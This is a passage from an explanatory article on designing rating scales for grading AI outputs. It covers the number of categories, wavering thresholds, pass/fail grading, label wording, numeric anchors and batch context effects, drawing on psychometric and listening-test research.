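Retest reliability is the correlation between ratings on the two occasions, and internal consistency measures how strongly the answers to the five questions correlate with each other. For the t column, the researchers compared the third of people who gave their shop or restaurant the highest overall ratings with the third who gave the lowest. A larger t means the scale separated these groups more clearly.

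Scales with two to four categories did worst on almost every measure. Retest reliability peaked at eight and nine categories and was significantly lower with 101. The differences in discrimination are less certain, since only the three-category scale differed significantly from the scales with 9 and 101 categories. The two groups that the scales had to distinguish were also defined by overall ratings from 0 to 100, which may have favoured the 101-point scale. People rated the five-category scale easiest to use and the 101-point scale hardest.

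These figures don't carry over directly to AI outputs. Each person rated a shop or restaurant of their own choice, so a lenient person who gave high ratings on both occasions raised the retest reliability. In a comparison of chatbots, the same leniency would count as error.

Yang and colleagues also asked 3,434 Taiwanese students aged about 14 to rate how much they would like various activities. Different classes used different scales, from five points to a continuous line. For interest in practical work, reliability rose from 0.626 with five categories to 0.729 with seven and 0.765 with nine. It then stayed between 0.763 and 0.800 up to 20 categories, but reached 0.835 with 101 and 0.841 with the continuous line. Across all six types of interest, the gains slowed at about 7.6 categories.

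In both studies, most of the gain comes by seven to nine categories, but the results for 101 categories conflict. Yang and colleagues suggest that earlier methods of analysis underestimated the reliability of fine scales. The results may also conflict because the studies measured reliability differently. In Preston and Colman's data, internal consistency was as high with 101 categories as with seven, and only the correlation between the two occasions fell. Yang and colleagues estimated reliability from answers given in a single session. A person may use a 101-point scale consistently for half an hour, giving about 80 to everything they like, and use it differently two weeks later. Steady habits such as favouring the ends of the scale can also make answers look more consistent, and Yang and colleagues did not examine them.

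### Why researchers recommended two, seven and twenty categories

Garner concluded in 1960 that more than 20 categories give the most information. Green and Rao put the useful limit at six or seven in 1970, and Matell and Jacoby suggested in 1971 that two or three may be enough. The three recommendations are based on different measurements.

Garner compared seven scales with 4 to 20 categories and measured how well the ratings distinguished items. Discrimination improved as the number of categories rose, and he saw no loss of information. This standard favours a longer scale even if the improvement is slight, because it doesn't account for the rater's extra effort. Extra responses had also done no harm in his earlier experiment with Hake on pointer positions.

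Green and Rao's *Rating scales and information recovery* (1970) reports a numerical simulation of how well an analysis could recover a known solution from ratings, depending on the number of scales and the number of categories in each. Recovery improved little beyond six or seven categories. This is consistent with the coarseness formula, since seven categories leave only 2% of the variance to recover. Because no people rated anything, the simulation can show diminishing gains but not whether people use long scales badly.

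Matell and Jacoby gave questionnaires to 18 groups of 20 students, using a different number of categories for each group, from 2 to 19. They found that the reliability of the students' scores, both within one session and over time, did not depend on the number of categories. But estimates from groups of 20 are imprecise. If the correlation between two occasions is 0.80, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.92. Differences like those in Preston and Colman's table would be hard to detect, particularly if reliability stops rising at seven categories, because then only the five shortest scales would show the rise.

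*Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Responses* (Viswanathan and Sudman, 1992) distinguishes scales meant to show how people differ from scales meant to show how products or other items differ. This distinction explains much of the conflict. Scales that compare people usually combine many questions, so the number of categories matters less. Graders of AI outputs compare items, so Garner's results are more relevant to them than Matell and Jacoby's.

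Viswanathan and Sudman also question whether finer discrimination is always worth having. A shopper may think of breakfast cereals as either high or low in calories, yet rate them consistently on a five-point scale when given one. The difference between a 4 and a 5 would then be reliable but might not affect what the shopper buys. To find out how many levels people naturally use, the researchers had them sort products into groups by one attribute at a time. When people later rated the products, they used fewer points of the scale for attributes that had produced fewer groups. Developers could have users sort AI outputs in the same way before writing a rubric. This would show which distinctions users make unprompted, but not every distinction that matters, since a user may overlook a false claim that an expert would catch.

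### Thresholds that waver

More categories make grading worse if graders can't hold the extra thresholds still. Let w be the amount by which a threshold c has moved when the grader judges a particular output. The output passes the threshold when

q + e > c + w

which is the same as q + (e − w) > c. A wavering threshold therefore has the same effect as extra noise in the grader's reading of the output. If the two are independent, their variances add. The noise of 0.7 in the two-output example could consist of 0.5 from reading the outputs and 0.5 from wavering thresholds, since √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.7. If those graders could keep their thresholds fixed, about 130 per output would be enough instead of 225. Letting them give unrounded grades would save only 33.

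In *Signal detection with criterion noise*, Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009) challenged the usual assumption in memory research that people's thresholds for choosing each rating don't waver. In a later experiment, people judged whether they had studied each word in a list, using two, four or eight options from "sure no" to "sure yes". Those with more options appeared to recognise the words less well, although the memory task was the same. In *On the Measurement of Criterion Noise in Signal Detection Theory*, Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2013) defended their doubts that wavering thresholds contribute much to such results.

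Splitting the task may avoid the problem. In another memory experiment, 96 students decided whether each word was old or new, then rated their confidence on a scale of 4, 5, 20 or 100 points. Scale length did not significantly affect how well they told old words from new ones. A grader could similarly decide whether an answer is acceptable before rating how good it is. Some people also shorten long scales themselves. On a 99-point confidence scale, they often answered in steps of five.

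People also differ more in how they use an assigned scale when it is long. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, Kutscher and Eid (2024) found that 54–61% of respondents who picked their scale's length used the scale in the ordinary way, compared with 38–45% of those assigned a scale. Among those assigned a scale, ordinary use was more common when the scale was short. Letting every grader pick a scale would make their grades hard to compare, so this finding is more useful as a reason to keep a shared scale short.

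In *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) simulated how the number of rating categories affects accuracy. They drew true scores from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, added noise and placed evenly spaced thresholds between −2 and 2. When the noise stayed the same for every scale, accuracy improved up to somewhere between 5 and 10 categories and then levelled off. When the noise grew in proportion to the number of categories, accuracy peaked and then fell. The best number of categories was 7 if each one added 0.025 to the noise's standard deviation, 5 if it added 0.05 and 4 if it added 0.1.

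A short calculation gives nearly the same answers. With k categories over a range R, rounding contributes a variance of about (R/k)²/12. If each category adds an amount a to the standard deviation of the noise, the noise contributes (ak)². The sum of the two is smallest when

k = √(R / (a√12))

With R = 4, this gives 6.8, 4.8 and 3.4 categories for the three rates. Because of the square root, noise that grows four times as fast only halves the best number of categories. This may be one reason recommendations so often fall between four and nine.

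Nobody has measured the value of *a* for people who grade AI outputs, and the assumption that noise grows steadily may be wrong. Sun and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Haslbeck and colleagues in which people reported their moods six times a day for two weeks. Reports on a continuous line correlated more strongly with measures of mental health than reports on a seven-point scale did. But *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarises an influential 1980 review by Cox, which concluded that two or three options are too few, that more than nine add little benefit, and that no single number suits every purpose.

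### Merging neighbouring categories

Developers who already have grades can test whether the threshold between two neighbouring categories was useful by merging them, for example by turning every 5 into a 4, and recalculating how well the grades separate the outputs. If separation falls, graders were using the threshold to record a real difference. Otherwise, the threshold added little except noise.

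Stone and Wright (1994), in *Maximizing rating scale information*, applied this test to a questionnaire about fear with five categories: "not at all", "a little", "somewhat", "more" and "a lot". They used a Rasch model to calculate how well each possible grouping of these categories separated the respondents. The best grouping had three levels, with "somewhat", "more" and "a lot" merged into one. One of the two-level groupings did almost as well as the original five categories.

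Merging categories can improve a measurement even though it discards information. If one person answers "somewhat" and another "more" to express the same fear, their answers differ only because they understand the words differently. Merging the two categories removes this difference along with any real one, so it helps if the real difference was smaller. In this scale, "more" is a likely source of the problem because the label leaves the comparison unspecified.

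A five-category scale has four thresholds, so there are 14 ways to merge adjacent categories and still have at least two levels. The best of the 14 will look good partly by luck, so developers should check it on new grades and on the kind of outputs they expect in future. If a set contains few excellent answers, merging 4 and 5 loses almost no information in that set, but the threshold between them may matter a great deal for a better chatbot. According to *Communication Validity and Rating Scales*, responses such as "don't know" and "does not apply" usually have no place in the order, and it is often better to count them as missing.

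Merging rating levels removes every disagreement between the levels that are combined, whether or not they recorded real differences in quality, so higher agreement afterward doesn't show that the separate levels were useless. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people graded a language model's answers on a five-level rubric. The paper gives their κ as 0.45 in one passage and 0.54 in another, and it rose to 0.68 when the levels were merged into two. In an earlier round, the graders were one person and a language model. Their agreement was higher than the two people's on two levels (0.76) but lower on five (0.42), because the model tended not to make finer distinctions that the people made.

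### Grading only pass or fail

Some developers use only two categories. AI Evals FAQ's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) argues that graders using a 1-5 scale disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and choose middle grades to avoid hard decisions. It also argues that pass/fail grading is faster and needs a smaller sample to detect a difference.

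The threshold model gives the opposite result for sample size if noise stays the same. A grade from 1 to 5 equals 1 plus the number of thresholds the output passes, and a pass/fail grade keeps only one of those four thresholds. For the outputs at 3.6 and 3.8, with noise of 0.7, the number of graders depends heavily on where the pass mark lies:

| Grades | Graders needed per output |
|---|---|
| Unrounded | 192 |
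| Whole numbers | 225 |
| Pass/fail, pass mark at 3.5 | 310 |
| Pass/fail, pass mark at 4.5 | 500 |
| Pass/fail, pass mark at 2.5 | 960 |

Pass/fail grading could still be the better choice if it makes graders more consistent, which is plausible because they have only one threshold to remember. With the pass mark at 3.5, 225 graders would be enough only if the noise fell from 0.7 to about 0.6. With the pass mark at 2.5, the same reduction would raise the number of graders needed to about 1,100, because almost every grader would then pass both outputs.

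Using only two categories doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Autorubric*, the second round of annotation agreed with the original labels at κ = 0.62 for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, and κ = 0.78 for helpfulness, which had several levels. These figures are not fully comparable, because the one for helpfulness gives partial credit for near misses, which are impossible on a yes-or-no criterion. But even though factual accuracy seems well suited to pass or fail, graders still had to decide how serious an error must be to count.

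A pass/fail scale prevents unsure graders from choosing a middle rating, but it doesn't make them sure. If half the graders pass an answer, it may be mediocre, or some may find it excellent and others useless. On a five-category scale, a mediocre answer would get mostly 3s and a divisive one would get 1s and 5s.

The most useful part of the FAQ's advice is to replace one broad grade with several narrow checks. Instead of grading accuracy from 1 to 5, a developer can list five facts that the answer should contain and count how many are there. The count runs from 0 to 5, which gives six levels instead of five. Each check has a clear boundary, and the sum keeps detail that a single pass or fail would lose. The method suits qualities that can be split into countable parts, so it often works for accuracy but usually not for tone. It also counts every fact equally unless the developer assigns different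 weights, so an answer that omits a dangerous drug interaction can score the same as one that omits a brand name.

A pass/fail grade makes most sense when it feeds a decision with only two outcomes, such as whether to show a medical answer to a patient. It works less well for tracking a system that keeps improving. When half the outputs pass, a grade can carry up to 1 bit of information; when 95% pass, the limit is 0.29 bits, and further improvements barely show. A developer who grades on five levels can still merge them into pass and fail for the decision, but one who recorded only pass or fail has to grade the outputs again to find out which passing answers were better.

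## What the words on the categories do

Graders use a category's label to judge roughly how much quality the category requires, and so where to put the threshold below it. If 4 on a five-category scale is labeled "good", a grader who reserves that word for high-quality outputs will set a higher c(3), the threshold between 3 and 4, than one who uses it freely.

### When graders read a label differently

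Suppose category 4 is labeled "mostly correct", and an answer contains nine true statements and one wrong dose. Two graders both notice the error. One counts the statements and gives the answer a 4. The other thinks an answer is mostly correct only if its errors are harmless, and gives it a 3.

In the threshold model, suppose c(3), the threshold between a 3 and a 4, is 3.5 for the first grader and 4.0 for the second, and both graders' noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. An answer with a quality of 3.7 gets at least a 4 from the first grader 66% of the time and from the second 27% of the time. If the first grades one chatbot's answers and the second grades another's, two equally good chatbots will seem to differ, and grading more answers will make the false difference look more certain. Developers can avoid this by having each grader grade both chatbots.

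A statistical correction for severity removes only part of the problem. For grader j, the threshold above category k can be written as

c(j, k) = c(k) + s(j) + m(j, k)

where s(j) is the grader's general severity and m(j, k) is the shift that comes from how they read the labels on either side of that threshold. The many-facet Rasch model described earlier estimates one severity per grader. A grader who is lenient in general but very demanding about the word "excellent" has a large m at the top of the scale, which that single number can't capture. Statisticians can estimate separate thresholds for each grader, but only if each has graded many outputs.

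Graders may also disagree about which quality a word refers to. Speech researchers often ask listeners to rate clips from 1 to 5 and average the ratings into a mean opinion score. The international standard for telephone speech labels the categories, from 5 down to 1, "excellent", "good", "fair", "poor" and "bad", but researchers often add their own descriptions. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) defines "poor" as heavily robotic speech that is uncomfortable to listen to, while *Structured Spectral Compression based Low-Bitrate Secure Speech Communications for Internet of Things* (2026) defines it as speech that is difficult to understand. A heavily robotic voice that pronounces every word clearly would get a 2 on the first scale but probably at least a 3 on the second. The two papers' mean scores are therefore not comparable, even though their scales have the same range and nearly the same labels.

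The *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* descriptions also combine naturalness with intelligibility, so some clips don't fit any category. If a voice sounds human but garbles half the words, each listener has to decide which quality counts for more.

The telephone standard avoids this in a second set of labels, which the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Research Related to New Audiovisual Quality Recommendation, 2011* (2011) quotes. These labels describe only how much effort a listener needs to understand the sentences. In the top category the listener can relax completely, in the middle one the listener needs moderate effort, and in the lowest the listener can't understand any meaning with any feasible effort. Listeners may still disagree about what "moderate" means, but they are all judging effort.

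### Labelling every category or only the ends

Many scales label only the lowest and highest categories, so graders have to work out the rest from the numbers. In a 1953 experiment, Bendig and J. B. Hughes studied how the amount of verbal labelling and the number of categories affected transmitted information. Davis, Wellens and DeMaio cite it in *Designing Response Scales in an Applied Setting* as one of the experiments behind the common advice to use between three and nine categories. They also cite another of Bendig's 1953 experiments, on self-ratings, as evidence that more labels make ratings more reliable.

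Labels could raise transmitted information by bringing graders' thresholds together. The earlier pair of graders who differed by one level transmitted only 1.25 bits when the record didn't show who gave each grade. With clear labels that gave both the same thresholds, they would have transmitted 2 bits. But a label can also reduce the variety of grades, for example if it is so undemanding that most outputs qualify for it.

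Experiments have had mixed results on whether scales are more reliable with a label on every point or only at the ends. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) cites a 1990 finding by Krosnick and Berent that labeling every point is more reliable. Davis and colleagues list other studies that found the same, but also two that found the opposite, by Andrews in 1984 and Krosnick in 1993.

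Davis and colleagues then ran their own comparison in 300 telephone interviews about diet and health. They asked the same questions twice in each interview and correlated the answers to measure reliability. Full labelling made answers more reliable for seven of ten questions about agreement, but only among people with at least some college education. For three of six questions about importance, it made answers less reliable among people with less education. It did not affect reliability for questions about how often people did something.

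The importance labels were "not at all important", "not too important", "somewhat important", "important" and "very important". The researchers suspect that these were too wordy, and so hard to keep in mind over the phone. A grader who can see the labels on a screen doesn't have this difficulty. The experiment was also not very sensitive, because around 60% of the answers about agreement and importance fell into the top category.

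Labelling every category becomes harder as the number of categories grows. Southern Illinois University's scale research site notes that the meaning of a 10 on an 11-point scale is less clear than that of a 4 on a five-point scale. A writer who needs eleven labels soon turns to modifiers such as "fairly" and "rather", which people find hard to rank. In *The Perceived Favorableness of Selected Scale Anchors and Response Alternatives* (Matthews, Wright and colleagues, 1978), 51 US Army officers and enlisted personnel rated how favourable well over 100 phrases sounded and marked any whose meaning was unclear. More than half of the phrases they marked contained "pretty" or "rather". They rated "neutral" consistently, but the researchers still recommended "borderline" in many cases because "neutral" can mean more than one thing.

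The Army project also shows how easily people misread instructions. Of the first 92 questionnaires returned, 60 were unusable because the soldiers had apparently rated how much they liked each phrase as a description. The researchers had to send the questionnaire out again with a longer explanation.

### Uneven distances between labels

Developers who average grades from 1 to 5 assume that the labels are evenly spaced. Spector (1976), in *Choosing Response Categories for Summated Rating Scales*, argued that researchers often choose labels arbitrarily and that the spacing may be uneven. He used data from 107 undergraduates to measure the positions of common labels for agreement, evaluation and frequency, so that researchers could pick evenly spaced ones. He also recommended measuring the labels again for each new population.

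In *Improving Cross-National Survey Research by Measuring the Intensity of Response Categories*, Smith (1997) asked 117 American adults to place 27 phrases on a 21-point scale from disagreement to agreement. If the points run from 0 to 20, "completely disagree" scored 0.8, "disagree a little" 7.1, "agree a little" 12.1 and "completely agree" 19.4. The phrases for a middle position all scored close to 10. "Disagree" and "not agree" both scored 3.5, so a scale that included both would have two names for one level.

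In this example, graders use five of these labels to say how much they agree that an answer is helpful. The table is based on the assumption that each threshold lies halfway between two neighbouring labels.

| Label | Measured position | Grade | Opinions that get this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely disagree | 0.8 | 1 | Up to 4.0 |
| Disagree a little | 7.1 | 2 | 4.0 to 8.6 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | about 10 | 3 | 8.6 to 11.1 |
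| Agree a little | 12.1 | 4 | 11.1 to 15.8 |
| Completely agree | 19.4 | 5 | Above 15.8 |

Because the gap between "agree a little" and "completely agree" is wide, two answers that a grader places at 11.5 and 15.5 both get a 4, although they are four points apart. The gap around the middle is narrow, so answers at 10.9 and 11.2 get a 3 and a 4 even though they are almost equal.

Averaging over many graders reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. With noise of 2 points, an improvement from 9 to 11 raises the mean grade by 0.65, while one from 13 to 15 raises it by only 0.42. A developer comparing the mean grades would wrongly conclude that the first change to the chatbot had helped more.

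The labels for speech and picture quality have a similar problem, because people don't always see them as evenly spaced. When asked to mark the five labels on a line from the worst quality they can imagine to the best possible, English speakers put "poor" and "bad" in nearly the same place, while Japanese speakers space the Japanese labels evenly. *The Validity of CCIR Quality Indicators Along a Graphical Scale* found that the Dutch labels for television pictures were unevenly spaced and that people differed widely about where each word belonged.

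By contrast, *Graphic Scaling of Qualitative Terms* (1986) tested people in five areas of the United States and in Rome, and found regular intervals between the categories and only slight differences between places. It still concluded that the categories give only an order, and recommended other scales for measuring distances.

### Whether people use the words or the layout

*On the Use of Graphic Scales in Modern Listening Tests* (Zielinski, Brooks and Rumsey, 2007) suggests that listeners may ignore what the labels on a scale mean. In three tests, listeners rated sounds along a line marked with quality labels. Uneven differences in meaning between the labels were expected to distort the ratings, but listeners used the line almost as if the labels were evenly spaced. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences likewise cites a comparison in which labelled and unlabelled scales gave identical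 results, and concludes that experimenters can safely change the labels.

Labels still attract ratings even if listeners ignore their meaning. In the University of Surrey's *Reports on Progress*, listeners who were free to use any value on a continuous scale chose the labelled values more often than others. They also slightly preferred values exactly halfway between labels.

The evidence from different countries is harder to interpret. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences describes an experiment in which people at six laboratories in the United States, France, Germany and Poland rated the same video clips with sound. With at least 24 people per laboratory, the mean scores from any two laboratories correlated at 0.97 or more, and the language of the labels had little effect. However, a correlation stays the same if everyone in one country scores half a point higher. *ODAQ* (2024),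 a dataset of rated audio, found this kind of offset between two laboratories and suggests that listeners may have understood the quality labels differently. Different readings of the labels can't be the whole explanation, because the two laboratories' scores for one type of audio processing matched almost perfectly.

An offset matters little if a team only wants to rank systems, but it matters a lot if the team reports that its system is "good" because the mean score is 4. Zielinski (2016) warns researchers against such conclusions in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*. Balyka and Zielinski (2025) tested more than 120 listeners in *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests* and found that the spread of quality among the clips distorted ratings more than the labels did.

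These results from listening tests may not apply to graders of text. A listener who rates sounds along a line on the screen can ignore the words and divide the line evenly, and most listening tests present several versions of the same sound to compare. A grader choosing between "mostly helpful" and "completely helpful" for a single answer has less to rely on besides the words. The audio results probably apply best to scales that show a row of numbers with a short adjective under each, and least to rubrics with a full sentence for every level.

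In *Questionnaire Construction Manual Annex*, a 1989 review for the US Army, Babbitt and Nystrom similarly concluded that minor flaws in labels had not harmed the reliability of questionnaires. But reliable grades can be too generous, for example if every grader thinks "good" requires very little.

### Labels that push grades to the top

Many performance ratings cluster near the top of their scales. French-Lazovik and Gibson (1984), in *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters*, traced part of this to the labels. The usual sets of labels were more negative than people had believed, so raters had to use the upper categories to describe ordinary performance. Replacing them with labels fitted to the range of real performance changed both the average rating and the skew.

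The same thing can happen with a chatbot whose answers are all at least adequate. If the scale has "terrible", "bad", "adequate", "good" and "excellent", graders will rarely use the bottom two categories. The developer could relabel those two to separate adequate answers from good ones.

Unevenly spaced labels may separate outputs better than evenly spaced ones. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old manual on rating employees, recommends making the second and fourth of five phrases closer in meaning to the middle one than to the extremes, because this spreads out the ratings.

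Suppose the quality of outputs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and five labels stand for qualities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If graders always choose the nearest label without error, 38% of outputs get the middle grade. If new wording moves the labels at −1 and 1 to −0.6 and 0.6, the middle grade's share falls to 24%, and the information a grade can carry rises from 2.04 to 2.18 bits. The second set is better for a developer who only wants to tell outputs apart, but its grades are not evenly spaced, so averaging them as if they were would be less accurate.

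### The numbers beside the labels

Numbers can change the meaning of a label even when its words stay the same. In 1988, interviewers asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life, using a ladder with eleven steps that ran from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The steps were numbered 0 to 10 for half of the adults and −5 to +5 for the other half.

Schwarz and colleagues report that 34% of the first group chose a step from 0 to 5, but only 13% of the second group chose a matching step from −5 to 0. After the researchers converted both scales to 0 to 10, the mean was 6.4 for the first group and 7.3 for the second. Only 4% of the second group chose a negative number, so most of that group's answers fell between 0 and 5, which is half of the scale. By the formula for variety given earlier, answers could carry about 2.8 bits on the first scale and about 2.5 on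 the second.

The researchers think that people used the numbers to work out what "not at all successful" meant. The lowest step seems to mean an absence of success when it is numbered 0, but failure when it is numbered −5 and 0 is in the middle. Someone whose life has gone reasonably well without any great triumph might choose 4 on the first scale but would not choose the equivalent −1 on the second, because they have not failed.

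To check whether people simply dislike giving themselves a negative score, the researchers had 101 students fill in anonymous questionnaires about either their own success and childhood happiness or their parents'. The numbers had a similar effect on both, which vanity alone would not predict. In a third experiment, 22 students read another person's answers and guessed facts about that person's life. They guessed 2.2 visits to the doctor in the past month when the person had rated satisfaction with their health as −4, but 1.0 when the rating was 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is the same step.

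*The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales*, by Sangster, Willits and colleagues, reports 24 further experiments comparing scales from 1 to 7 with scales from −3 to +3. In each of seven samples of university students and staff, people rated their university more favourably on the scale with negative numbers. In one sample, 92% chose a step above the middle on this scale, compared with 84% on the other. The differences were smaller than in the German survey, perhaps because these questionnaires did not show a ladder. The pattern reversed on the one question where most people leaned toward the negative end.

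Labeling every category with words may keep the numbers from influencing ratings. In four of the experiments, all seven points had verbal labels, and changing the numbers made no significant difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not ask the same four questions with labels only at the ends. It fits the explanation that people turn to the numbers when the words leave them unsure.

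A scale from −5 to +5 can confuse graders when it measures a quality such as toxicity, which runs from none to a lot. One grader may give a harmless answer −5 because the label there is "not at all toxic". Another may give it 0 and keep the negative numbers for answers that are actively kind. If the scores are converted to a scale from 0 to 10, the first grader's becomes 0 and the second's becomes 5. Schwarz and colleagues advise starting a scale at zero when it measures the strength of a single attribute, so a toxicity scale could begin with 0 for "no toxic content".

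Negative numbers suit qualities with two opposite faults. A scale for an answer's length could run from −2, "much too short", to +2, "much too long", with 0 for the right length. The telephone standard's loudness scale also has opposite faults at its ends, but it runs from 1, "much quieter than preferred", to 5, "much louder than preferred", so the best score is 3. An average of 3 could mean that everyone was satisfied, or that half the listeners found the speech too loud and half found it too quiet. With either numbering, a developer should check how the ratings are spread before trusting the average.

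### Adjectives depend on what they describe

The meaning of a word on a rating scale depends on what is being rated, just as "large" means a different size for a mouse than for an elephant. Smith notes that people who "usually" vote do so about once a year, while people who "usually" dine out do so more than once a week. Likewise, graders may call a short poem "good" by the standards of greeting cards and a legal summary "good" by the standards of a law firm. A chatbot with a mean grade of 4 for poems and 3.5 for legal summaries therefore isn't necessarily better at poems.

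The other labels on a scale also affect what a word means. If a developer adds "outstanding" above "excellent", graders may rate more outputs "excellent" than before. Smith explains that some people avoid whichever category comes last, however extreme its label. Grades from before and after the new label was added are not directly comparable, even for the labels that stayed the same.

Taste researchers face a harder version of this problem because people differ in the sensations themselves. Some people taste bitterness far more intensely than others, but both groups may call the most bitter thing they know "very strong". In 1993, the psychologist Barry Green and colleagues introduced a labelled magnitude scale, a line on which each label is placed according to how intense people judge it to be. "Very strong" is only slightly above the middle, and the top label is "strongest imaginable". This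 corrects for the uneven spacing between labels, but people with different ranges of taste may still imagine different extremes.

Linda Bartoshuk and colleagues therefore changed the top label to the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind, such as pain or a blinding light. Suppose this extreme is equally intense for two people, but a bitter drink tastes twice as intense to one as to the other. They might rate the drink 60 and 30 out of 100, whereas on a scale limited to taste they could have given it the same rating. Pain researchers can compare patients in a similar way.

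The method works only if both people imagine an equally intense extreme at the top of the scale. If the first person's imagined extreme is 25% more intense than the second's, the first person's mark falls from 60 to 48, and the scale understates the difference. Someone who has been through severe pain may well imagine a more intense extreme than someone who has not.

A developer could copy the idea by labeling the top category "the best answer anyone could give". This would stop graders from adjusting the meaning of "excellent" to what they expect of a chatbot. But a cardiologist can imagine a much better answer about heart failure than a layperson can, so the two would again have different extremes in mind. People's strongest imaginable sensations may be similar enough to compare, but their ideas of the best possible answer depend on what they know.

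### What "expert level" fixes and leaves open

Some rubrics reserve their top category for outputs at "expert level". Graders are meant to compare these outputs with the work of specialists, which is a demanding standard. "Excellent" is less specific, because a grader could take it to mean excellent for a machine or for a first draft.

However, the label doesn't specify which expert to imagine. A family doctor and a heart surgeon are both experts on chest pain, and either could answer from memory or after an afternoon of reading the literature. Graders must also choose between a typical expert and a leading one. Suppose experts' answers have mean quality 4.0 and standard deviation 0.5. A grader who requires the work of a typical expert sets the threshold at 4.0, and one who requires the top tenth sets it at about 4.6. An answer of quality 4.3 passes with the first grader and fails with the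 second, even if both are experts and judge its quality perfectly.

The label also doesn't specify which qualities count. Experts make mistakes, so an answer with one false claim could still be at expert level. An accurate answer might fall short because it is poorly organised or does not explain its reasoning. A grader without specialist knowledge may judge by confident tone and technical vocabulary, which are easier to recognise than sound advice. In the model, this error is part of x, so moving the threshold can't correct it.

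A fuller level description can replace some of these decisions with things to check. For answers about medicines, the top level might require that the dose is right, that the answer mentions every dangerous interaction with the patient's other medicines, and that a practising pharmacist would send it unchanged. Graders who have the patient's medicine list and a reference book have little room to disagree about the first two conditions. The third still depends on which pharmacist they have in mind, but pharmacists make this kind of decision at work, so a developer can show the answer to several of them and count how many would send it.

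## How the other outputs in a batch move the boundaries

A pharmacist who has just read ten poor answers about medicines may pass an eleventh that they would have rejected after ten good ones. The level description is the same both times, but the pharmacist's thresholds have moved toward the answers in the batch. Psychologists have found similar shifts in ratings of squares, tones and immoral acts, and have a formula that predicts their direction and rough size.

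### Range-frequency theory

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people who rate the items in a set compromise between two habits. They divide the range from the lowest item to the highest into equal parts, one for each category, and they also try to use all the categories equally often. An item's rating is then a weighted average:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's place in the range, from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. F is the share of the set that ranks below the item. The weight w is often near 0.5. On a scale from 1 to 5, the expected grade is 1 + 4J.

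Suppose an output lies halfway between the worst and the best in its batch, so R is 0.5. If 80% of the batch ranks below it, J is 0.65 and the expected grade is 3.6. If 20% ranks below it, J is 0.35 and the expected grade is 2.4. A grader who rounds to whole numbers gives a 4 in the first batch and a 2 in the second. In the threshold model, both c(2) and c(3) are below the output in the first batch and above it in the second.

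A single extreme output can also lower other grades. In a large batch with qualities from 40 to 60 on some underlying measure, an output at 50 with half the batch below it gets a 3. If one output of quality 80 is added, the output at 50 is only a quarter of the way up the range, though its rank hardly changes. J therefore falls to about 0.375 and the grade to 2.5.

*How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* points out that the theory also implies that ratings differ more between items in a crowded part of the range. If two outputs are a tenth of the range apart, their grades differ by one point when 40% of the batch lies between them and by 0.3 points when 5% does.

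Thresholds that shift with the batch help a developer who only wants to separate the outputs in that batch, because graders' habit of using all the categories with equal frequency increases the information a grade can carry. But the more the thresholds depend on the batch, the less a grade means to someone who doesn't know what else was in it.

### Squares and the number of categories

Parducci and Wedell (1986), in *The category effect with rating scales*, studied whether the number of categories changes how much the other items in a set shift a rating. People rated the sizes of squares. Some saw a set with many small squares and a few large ones, and others saw the reverse. The same square seems larger among mostly small ones, so its rating was higher in the first set. Some scales had two to nine verbal categories, and others were numeric and longer. Relative to the length of the scale,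 the shift was more than twice as large with three categories as with nine.

Repetition is a likely explanation. Suppose the smallest square makes up 40% of everything a person sees. With three categories, equal use would put a third of the ratings in each, so this square roughly fills the bottom category. With nine categories, equal use would put 11% in each, and the person would have to spread the same square over nearly four of them. Someone who recognises the square and wants to rate it consistently won't do that, so they use the categories unequally, and their ratings depend more on the range of sizes.

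If this is right, the advantage of longer scales should disappear when every square is a different size. Extra categories would then reduce the shift less for chatbot grades than they did for ratings of squares, because a grader usually sees each answer only once. A longer scale also gives graders more thresholds to keep consistent, so it would be an inefficient way to reduce the shift.

### Judging behaviour, patients and students

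Written descriptions are closer to AI outputs than squares are. Brewer (2003) describes an experiment in which Marsh and Parducci had people rate the morality of 27 kinds of behaviour, mixed with 29 others of low, medium or high morality. The raters could not tell which behaviours were among the 27. They rated the 27 as more moral when the other 29 were bad than when they were good.

Earlier outputs shift a grader's judgments most when they are of the same kind as the output being graded. In two experiments from *Specificity in contrast effects*, people first guessed whether each sample in a series came from a patient with schizophrenia. The samples were vocabulary definitions in one experiment and handwriting in the other. Highly disturbed samples strongly affected how people judged later samples of the same kind, but affected their judgments of other material significantly less. In a batch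 that mixes poems with legal summaries, a grader who has read several brilliant poems might therefore still judge the summaries much as before.

This matters to clinicians because a patient's diagnosis shouldn't depend on who else came in that day. In *Reducing the Dependence of Clinical Judgment on the Immediate Context*, Wedell, Parducci and Lane (1990) tested whether changing the number of categories and the type of anchors that define the scale would reduce the problem. Developers can change both in a rubric.

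Range-frequency theory predicts that the other items in a batch can reverse the order of two items only when the rating combines several qualities. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) extended the theory to ratings of students' overall performance on two exams. In their general version, the impression of each exam score depends on the other scores on that exam, and the overall rating depends on how the combined impressions are distributed.

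Suppose graders weight accuracy and style equally, and w is 0.5 for both. Answer B is ahead on style by 0.15 of the range, with 15% of the batch between the two answers, so B is judged 0.15 better on style. Answer A is ahead on accuracy by 0.10 of the range. If 10% of the batch lies between them on accuracy, A is judged only 0.10 better on accuracy, and B wins overall. If 40% lies between them, A is judged 0.25 better and wins, even though neither answer has changed.

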